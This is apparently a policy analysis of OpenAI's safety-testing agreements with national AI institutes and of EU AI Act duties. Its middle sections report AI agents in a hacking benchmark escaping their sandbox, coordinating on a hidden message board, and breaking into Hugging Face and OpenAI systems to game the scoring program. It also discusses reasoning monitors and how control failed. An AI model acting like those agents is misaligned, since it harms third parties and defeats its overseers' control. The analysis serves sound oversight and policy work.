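Another possible weakness is that OpenAI helps fund UK AISI's work. It committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI created, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The fund supports outside researchers who study how to keep AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals. In February 2026 the institute put the fund's total at £27 million, so OpenAI's contribution is large. The grant doesn't pay for the institute's tests of OpenAI's models, and the findings on GPT-6 Astra suggest that it hasn't made the testers timid. But if UK AISI fell out with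 OpenAI, it could lose this funding as well as access to the company's models.

### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. According to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), the memorandum's purpose is "to explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarking and cybersecurity. The parties will discuss safety in particular industries, share knowledge of test methods, and look for evaluations that would work internationally.

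The institute summarised the memorandum in Japanese and English. In the English summary, the parties agree to share insights and best practices, but in the Japanese one they agree only to exchange views about sharing them. Neither summary mentions access to models, non-public tools or a specific project.

The wording may be vague because the institute prefers to start with a broad text and settle the details later, not because OpenAI was holding back. Anthropic had signed a similar memorandum with the institute on 29 October 2025. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes it as an agreement to exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate the abilities, limits and risks of their models. OpenAI's version mainly adds cybersecurity.

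Such an agreement still gives each side people to contact and a reason to meet regularly, which would help if a Japanese tester found a serious flaw in ChatGPT. But researchers could do most of what the agreement describes by going to the same conferences.

OpenAI's separate arrangement with Japan's Digital Agency has little to do with testing. On 2 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the agency would offer government employees Gennai, an AI tool that runs on OpenAI's technology. The company also planned to seek a Japanese government security certification. OpenAI's work with the safety institute started almost eight months after this announcement and is much less practical.

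The Digital Agency may have more bargaining power than the safety institute. A government that buys a product can write conditions into the contract, such as a right to test each new version in Japanese before civil servants use it. If the supplier refuses, the government can buy something else. The Polish government could demand similar conditions from any company that sells it a chatbot, whatever NASK's agreement with OpenAI contains.

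### South Korea

South Korea's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 16 June 2026, less than three weeks after the Japanese signing. The memorandum covers safety assessments in "high-risk sectors", according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). The institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, linked this to AI's growing effect on critical infrastructure and national security.

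The memorandum grew out of a broader agreement on AI that OpenAI and the South Korean science ministry signed in October 2025. The ministry's second vice minister met twice with senior OpenAI officials in 2026 and discussed how to cooperate on safety, Digital Today reported.

Its most specific aim is the assessment framework for Korean language and society. The parties haven't published a design, but a translated American test would not be enough. Korean verb endings change with the speaker's relationship to the listener, so a tester would want to check that the model refuses the same harmful request in both formal and casual speech. An American test of whether a chatbot protects personal data might cover social security numbers, but a Korean one should cover resident registration numbers, which identify people in many dealings with the state and with banks.

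Like NASK with its Polish tests, the Korean institute could do much of this without OpenAI. OpenAI's help would matter if the institute wanted to know why the model had failed, or to repeat the test on the next model before its release. NASK, which has its own agreement with the Korean institute, would be a natural partner.

So far, the memorandum contains more intentions than commitments. The parties left the specific tasks and the schedule to later talks between their staff. Reports of the signing don't mention access to unreleased models or to OpenAI's internal tools. The headline of Bernama's *S. Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) overstates what the article reports, because an alliance normally places obligations on its members.

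South Korea had also joined GTAC, so it has almost the same arrangements as Poland, with access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models and a separate agreement stating an intention to cooperate on AI safety. Government defenders can use the models straight away, but the safety agreement produces nothing until both sides agree on a task.

The Korean institute can share its ideas through the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network met in Seoul in July 2026, a month after the signing, to continue work on common evaluation practices, according to UK AISI. It has also run joint tests of AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats. A Korean framework would be more useful if other members adopted it than if only OpenAI had seen it.

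### How the Polish agreement compares

South Korea's science ministry counted its memorandum as OpenAI's fourth with a national AI safety institute, after those with the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. No other institute seems to have signed between June and October, so NASK's agreement would be the fifth and the first in the European Union. Several other countries have access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models or are included in its plan for common standards, but neither arrangement is an agreement to test OpenAI's models.

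A country can also learn about these models from another country's institute. UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety the following month. In 2024, the American and British institutes agreed to share access to models as well as research. NASK might learn more about OpenAI's models from an agreement with UK AISI than from its agreement with OpenAI, at least in the first year, though the British testers would have to keep some of what they know confidential.

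The American agreement produced a public report in less than four months. By early December 2026 the Japanese agreement was six months old and the Korean one almost as old, and neither seems to have led to a published test of an OpenAI model. The American institute had settled access at the start and had an experienced British partner, which makes the comparison a little unfair but is also the most likely reason it got results so quickly. NASK's agreement is only six weeks old, and its detailed terms remain undisclosed.

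In the table below, "unknown" means that the answer isn't clear from public accounts of the agreement. The entry on American tools is cautious because NIST describes what developers in general provide, without naming OpenAI.

| Country and date of agreement | Access before release | Non-public tools | Named projects | Published findings on OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, August 2024; since renegotiated | Yes | Probably, including models with reduced safeguards | Red-teaming of ChatGPT Agent | Joint report on o1; OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent test |
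| United Kingdom, July 2025; testing began earlier | Yes | Yes, including safeguard prototypes and monitors' reasoning | Red-teaming of safeguards against biological misuse | Joint report on o1; findings on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
| Japan, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None | None known |
| South Korea, June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Assessment framework for Korean language and society | None known |
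| Poland, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None | None known |

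## The 2026 events that raised demand for outside checks on OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreement with NASK just over three months after its AI agents broke into another company's computers. Reuters and Stanciuc mentioned the break-in when they reported the agreement. Earlier in October, OpenAI had defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, one of whom had been its technical contact for the outsiders investigating the break-in.

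### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to be able to reach the internet or contact each other, but they did both, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part.

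The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test, though nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways to pass. Many already had the right answer but expected the scoring program to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

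Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose model was behind it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company later found that the agents had gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems and could have changed its private source code.

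Hugging Face staff wanted AI to help them read more than 17,000 recorded events during their investigation. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the text contained real attack commands, a problem that OpenAI's GTAC programme tries to solve. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on their own computers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models for trusted defenders.

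OpenAI's security team got an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. By then the agents had resumed attacking OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they had gained administrator access to a group of its research computers. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) added that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

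The most damaging part of OpenAI's account covers the weeks before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. In early July, the agents caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected system. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

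OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors for the review after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI deactivated the experimental model and paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30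 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These changes are sensible and expensive, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's own statements that it is carrying them out.

### The lawsuit in San Francisco

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST claims that roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

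The case relies on two California laws. One prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. The other, in force since January 2026, bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. The second law doesn't obviously settle whether OpenAI acted "knowingly", because its managers did not know what the agents were doing. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The court may also have to consider whether LASST can bring the case, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's.

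If the case goes ahead, LASST could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, which an evaluator invited by the company cannot do.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

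OpenAI first said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and his fellow investigators later concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had the solutions, so hiding them better would not have prevented the break-in.

But the investigators depended on OpenAI at every stage. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on its own network. The agreed questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated and what it planned to change. Wijk and colleagues could describe the terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

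The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each visit led to substantial revisions to the report. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit they finally got a much larger set, covering most of the agents that had used the message board. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but the report would have been much less reliable if OpenAI had kept to the original plan.

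The investigators also needed OpenAI's technology to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI gave them free use worth about $400,000, more than NASK's entire grant for Eval FM. A NASK team would need similar help to investigate an incident of this size.

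### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are documents setting out why a system is safe enough. On 9 October OpenAI said publicly that it had fired the three for a "breach of trust", after finding that they had violated policies on sensitive information.

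Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's existing rules while the company was still writing policies for an unprecedented investigation.

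Of the other two, Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable, and said he removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

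OpenAI rejected this account and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak may have broken a clear rule, or he may have done what the investigation required and broken a rule that nobody had made clear.

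Either way, OpenAI's remaining employees have reason to be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Wijk and colleagues had interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had compiled its data. Evaluators learn much less from such interviews if each employee checks with a lawyer before answering.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it announced a pilot in which METR and three other private organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, disputes and conversations with employees. OpenAI announced the NASK agreement two weeks after its statement about the dismissals, but no public account connects the agreement to the dismissals.

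### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Evaluators face similar limits at Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. The nonprofit METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

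Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) shows that METR had far more time at Anthropic than at OpenAI. However, METR was no freer to publish at Anthropic.

| | OpenAI: Hugging Face incident | Anthropic: speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | Six days | Eleven weeks |
| Evaluators | Three, including one from Redwood Research | Equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff |
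| Contact with employees | Nine researchers | About fifteen interviews |
| Payment | None, but free AI use | None, but free AI use |
| Important redactions | Noted in the text, including some detail on the main model's training | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without these terms, readers might have assumed they were seeing the full case.

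The redactions also did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

### Why developers want confidentiality

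Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger reason than protecting an ordinary trade secret, because if Anthropic has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them could speed it up everywhere, including at companies with weaker safeguards. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

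Security is another good reason for secrecy. OpenAI's agents had found previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which called for coordinated disclosure, as CERT Polska's router flaws did. But that need usually fades once people have installed the patches, whereas a company may want to protect a training method for years.

A developer also needs to trust its staff with secrets, and OpenAI gave this as its reason for the dismissals. Outside checks require some confidentiality, because no company would let in an evaluator who might publish everything. The weakness of the present arrangements is that the company being examined decides what to redact. A public institute could read the full evidence in confidence and tell the public whether that evidence supports the conclusions. An independent referee could settle disputes over individual redactions.

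### What an outside institute could have changed

An institute that reviewed OpenAI's test environments before July might have prevented the break-in without finding any software flaws. It could have asked whether the reasoning monitors were running, what an agent should do when a task is impossible, and who would be told if an agent reached the internet. The first question alone would have exposed a serious gap. But a review would not have guaranteed safety. UK AISI, one of the most experienced public institutes, lost control of its own agents in a test that began only four days after OpenAI's disclosure.

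Incident reports might have limited the damage. If OpenAI had told an institute in early July that its agents were reaching the internet and leaving messages for each other, the institute would have had good reason to contact OpenAI when, on 16 July, Hugging Face described an attack by unknown AI agents. OpenAI might then have stopped its tests three days earlier, before the agents gained administrator access to its research computers. But the people handling the July outage did not know about the message board, so their report would probably have left out the most important fact. The institute would have needed to hear from the team that noticed the problem in May.

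A right to publish without permission would have helped most at Anthropic, where METR had seen the evidence but could not show it. It would have helped less in the Hugging Face investigation, because OpenAI had kept some questions out of scope and the investigators had no answers to them to publish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for outsiders to examine why such incidents happen, which would require a broader scope as well as permission to publish.

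A written agreement on what staff may tell evaluators would have made Korbak's conduct easier to judge and might have prevented the dispute, though no institute could have stopped OpenAI from dismissing its employees. NASK should ask for such an agreement before its researchers start work, and for a second contact at OpenAI in case the first leaves.

The NASK announcement mentions only one of these three powers, incident reporting, and only as part of OpenAI's case for common international standards. OpenAI did not promise to send NASK any reports. "Evaluating" AI systems could include reviewing the places where OpenAI tests them, but the company did not mention such a review or any right for NASK to publish. Incident reporting would probably be the easiest of the three to add, because CERT Polska already handles reports of ordinary cyberattacks.

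## What European law requires without any agreement

OpenAI offers its models to people and businesses in Poland, so it must obey the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act whatever it agrees with NASK. The Act requires OpenAI to test its most capable models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. NASK can't impose such fines, although it could work for the authorities that can.

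### How a model comes under the stricter rules

The EU AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform many different tasks. Any company that puts such a model on the European market must document it, give information about it to businesses that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Heavier duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. Roughly, these are models so capable that they could do widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

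C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of words or word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall into the class.

This threshold is crude, because a well-trained small model can be more dangerous than a poorly trained large one. The Commission can therefore classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results or the number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but that would be hard if the company advertises the model as the best in the world. Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it, so the notice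 may be due before training ends. OpenAI doesn't publish how much computation it uses to train its leading models, but the amount is almost certainly well above the threshold.

The company then has four further duties. It must evaluate the model, which includes red-teaming it and recording the results. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it from attack. These duties largely overlap with the three tasks in the NASK agreement. OpenAI has to look for vulnerabilities and strengthen its safeguards with or without the agreement, which only affects who might help.

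### What applies in December 2026

The rules for these models had already applied for a year when the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains. Headlines such as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) can give the impression that the rules began on that date.

The EU has amended the Act once. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The amendment, often called the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but it doesn't seem to have changed the four duties for models with systemic risk.

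| Rule | Applies from | Effect of the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | Apparently none |
| Power to investigate and fine their providers | 2 August 2026 | No delay |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | No delay |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Four extra months for older systems |
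| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New rule |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

The longer deadline for older models gives OpenAI little help. It doesn't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few days after the August 2025 cut-off, or the company's later models.

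The amendment also changed who supervises ChatGPT. When the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising the product too, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that national authorities will still supervise some exceptions. The change would not cover a chatbot that a Polish bank builds on an OpenAI model, because the bank and OpenAI are different companies.

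### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and uses the Commission's powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, lists four powers that began on 2 August: demanding documents and information, evaluating a model, ordering a company to fix a problem, and imposing fines.

The office would normally start by asking for documents. If these don't settle whether a company has obeyed the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the connection that business customers use or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. If an evaluation gives it serious grounds for concern, it can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from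 the European market.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, that would be 600 million. The office can impose this fine for breaking the four duties or for refusing access to a model for an evaluation. A company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The AI Act doesn't clearly allow the Commission to evaluate models before their release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the AI Office has no authority over an unreleased model. The Act also doesn't require the company to obtain approval before a release.

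The office is also small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Those staff have to deal with every major developer that sells in Europe, so they will probably rely heavily on companies' own reports and on outside experts.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes its duties so briefly that "evaluate the model" could mean months of red-teaming or a few hours of set questions. The Commission therefore had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to convince the AI Office in some other way.

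OpenAI signed, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all. (OpenAI has also signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which has more than 180 signatories and nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.)

Under the safety chapter, a company must test a model with systemic risk itself and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. There are two exceptions. The company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it looked for evaluators early enough and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

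The second exception could become a large loophole, because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. A company that sets high requirements for evaluators might truthfully report that nobody met them. If NASK became good at this work, Europe would have one more qualified evaluator, and companies would find it slightly harder to rely on the exception.

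After release, the company also has to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model. This includes its most capable versions, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards, though the level of access may vary by evaluator. The company publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train on their test questions without permission, or retaliate against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow rules on responsible testing and disclosure. NASK could apply for this access without mentioning the October agreement. OpenAI could refuse, but it would have to apply its published criteria, and the AI Office could ask how it had done so.

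The Code also gives deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

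The company must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Act itself requires a report only "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't signed the Code has more room to argue about what counts as late.

### Poland's regulator and NASK's part in the law

The bill to create a Polish AI regulator is now law. *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), published in Poland's official journal, Dziennik Ustaw, establishes the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji (KRiBSI), or Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence. Parliament appoints its chair for five years. The chair picks two deputies through an open competition, and the authorities for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecommunications each choose one of the other four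 members.

Most of the law took effect on 11 August 2026. The chapters on inspections, proceedings and fines followed on 28 October, five days after OpenAI and NASK announced their agreement. Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported on 30 September that complaints were already arriving. KRiBSI has since held its first meeting and opened its online services. The state may spend up to 23.74 million zlotys on the new system in 2027, well below the subsidy NASK received in 2025.

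Frontier models are not among KRiBSI's first targets. Before her appointment as chair, Pamela Krzypkowska said the first inspections would cover systems that judge employees' emotions and apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). These are sensible choices for a new regulator, because the harm is obvious and inspectors don't need access to unreleased models.

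KRiBSI's power over OpenAI is less clear. The EU Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and EU law takes priority over Polish law. The Polish law also applies its rules on AI systems to general-purpose models unless it provides otherwise, which, read alone, might let KRiBSI inspect OpenAI's models. That provision probably matters more for cooperation, since providers must cooperate with national authorities, and KRiBSI can ask the AI Office to use its powers if it needs help.

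The law names NASK only through its incident response team, CSIRT NASK, whose work CERT Polska carries out. KRiBSI and CSIRT NASK exchange information when they respond to incidents involving cybersecurity or the safety of AI systems.

In specially justified cases, KRiBSI can also require bodies supervised by the digital minister, which include NASK, to help with an inspection. NASK's specialists could then help inspectors work out how an AI system behaves and whether it complies with the Act. KRiBSI normally has to ask at least seven days ahead, or three in urgent cases. For each case it pays a flat rate of 1.5% of the average monthly wage in the business sector, around 140 zlotys, or a little over 30 euros. An hour of a good red-teamer's time costs more than that, so NASK would in effect be paying for the work out of its own budget.

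Neither the AI Act nor the Polish law lets NASK compel OpenAI to do anything, including hand over a model or document or make a repair. If NASK found a serious problem that OpenAI refused to fix, it could tell KRiBSI or use the AI Office's complaints tool, which is described as open to any person or organisation. The AI Office would then decide whether to act. A separate confidential channel exists for people who work with AI providers, which might interest OpenAI employees worried about talking to outsiders.

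### Could NASK work for the AI Office?

The AI Office could appoint NASK's researchers as experts for an evaluation, who would then use the Commission's right of access. Researchers could also join the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office and can alert it to a systemic risk. Panel members serve as individuals, so NASK could not join as an institute. The Commission can also name public laboratories as testing centres that give technical advice to it and to national authorities, and NASK might be a good candidate for Polish-language tests.

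The main obstacle is that experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the one under investigation. NASK coordinates the development of the PLLuM models, so it may count as a provider itself. OpenAI's lawyers would raise this. The Commission might accept NASK researchers who have never worked on PLLuM, but the Act doesn't settle whether working in a separate department makes them independent enough.

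Work with OpenAI could cause a similar problem. Testing its models for free would probably not disqualify anyone, since the AI Office needs people with experience of those models. Taking OpenAI's money would be much harder to defend. If NASK wants its evaluators to stay eligible, it should pay them itself and keep them off PLLuM and any commercial work for OpenAI.

### A break-in during an internal test

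Suppose a Californian developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack. Some run on a model it already sells in Europe, and others on an unreleased prototype. On 1 March they escape from the test network, break into a hosting company in Warsaw and copy its customers' files. The hosting company announces the attack on 4 March, and the next day the developer finds that its agents were responsible.

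The Act covers the model on sale, probably even when the developer is using it for internal research, because the developer's duties include reducing risks from a model's development as well as its use. The prototype's status is less clear because the Act's definition leaves out models used only for research before release. The developer could therefore argue that it needn't report a break-in by the prototype alone. Under the Code, however, companies should manage risk throughout a model's life, starting before release. No court seems to have decided the point. OpenAI could not have relied entirely on the research argument in the Hugging Face incident, because one of the models was already public.

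It is also uncertain whether the break-in is a "serious incident". The Act's list covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hacking isn't on the list, but copying personal files may violate data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and destroying the files might count as harm to property. The case would be weaker if the agents had looked around without copying anything. The answer is clearer for a developer that has signed the Code, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

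The developer discovered its model's involvement on 5 March, so if the five-day deadline applies, it must send the AI Office a first report by 10 March. It must also inform national authorities "as appropriate", which in this case probably means KRiBSI. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. Counting from discovery is fair to a developer that investigates quickly, but it also gives one with poor monitoring more time.

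If the hosting company is important enough to come under EU cybersecurity law, it must warn the Polish response teams within 24 hours of noticing a significant attack and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. It may also have to notify the data protection authority. NASK would therefore probably hear about the attack from the hosting company several days before the developer had to report anything, and without knowing that AI agents were responsible. The exchange of information between KRiBSI and CSIRT NASK would be useful because each might have information the other lacked.

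If the victim were in Texas, it would be less clear whether the developer had to report the incident to the AI Office. The duty to report incidents involving these models is not explicitly limited to harm in Europe, but the developer could argue that an American break-in with no European victims was outside the office's authority.

If the agents had escaped from the test network but been stopped before they reached anyone else's computers, the escape would probably not have counted as a serious incident. This is the most worrying gap in the rules, because an escape that does no damage is the best warning a regulator could get. OpenAI saw warning signs like this in May and early July 2026, and the incident rules probably didn't require it to tell anyone.

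After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog, 高 reported. That doesn't prove that OpenAI missed a deadline. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, and it published the news the next day. Even if the five-day limit applied, it had until 25 July to send a report. It is unclear whether it did.

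### Voluntary access and legal powers

The case for voluntary work is that a company shares more with willing partners than it would with investigators, as OpenAI did when UK AISI tested its safeguards. The AI Office could demand some of the same material, but it would have to write a formal request, wait for an answer and perhaps argue with lawyers about what the request covered. A company under investigation has reason to answer only what it was asked, and is unlikely to tell testers that they are looking in the wrong place.

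Voluntary testers can also start earlier, because a willing company can give them a model months before release. Under the Code, OpenAI has to give the AI Office its main safety report on a model by the time of release, and in some cases it can send the full version up to 15 working days later.

A company can withdraw voluntary access, and it is most likely to do so when testers have found a problem that would cost it money. Suppose NASK discovers two weeks before a major launch that a model readily helps with attacks on power stations. OpenAI could dispute the method, release the model anyway and refuse NASK further access. NASK could complain, but the AI Office could demand the test records, run its own evaluation and, if the danger were real, restrict the model in the EU. The AI Office could also investigate Meta, which didn't sign the Code and has no agreement with NASK.

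The AI Office's legal powers are useful only if it is willing to use them. It doesn't appear to have fined a general-purpose model provider yet, and the EU might hesitate to start with a large American one during a trade dispute. The results of compulsory tests also might not be published, because the Commission and its experts have to protect trade secrets. The public might therefore learn less from an AI Office evaluation than from one that UK AISI chose to publish.

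On balance, voluntary testing is better than the law for finding problems, but a reluctant company is more likely to fix them under legal pressure. The law also makes voluntary testing work better, because a company has a reason to cooperate voluntarily if it knows the AI Office can demand access. NASK could benefit from this only if its agreement with OpenAI allows it to report its findings to the AI Office.
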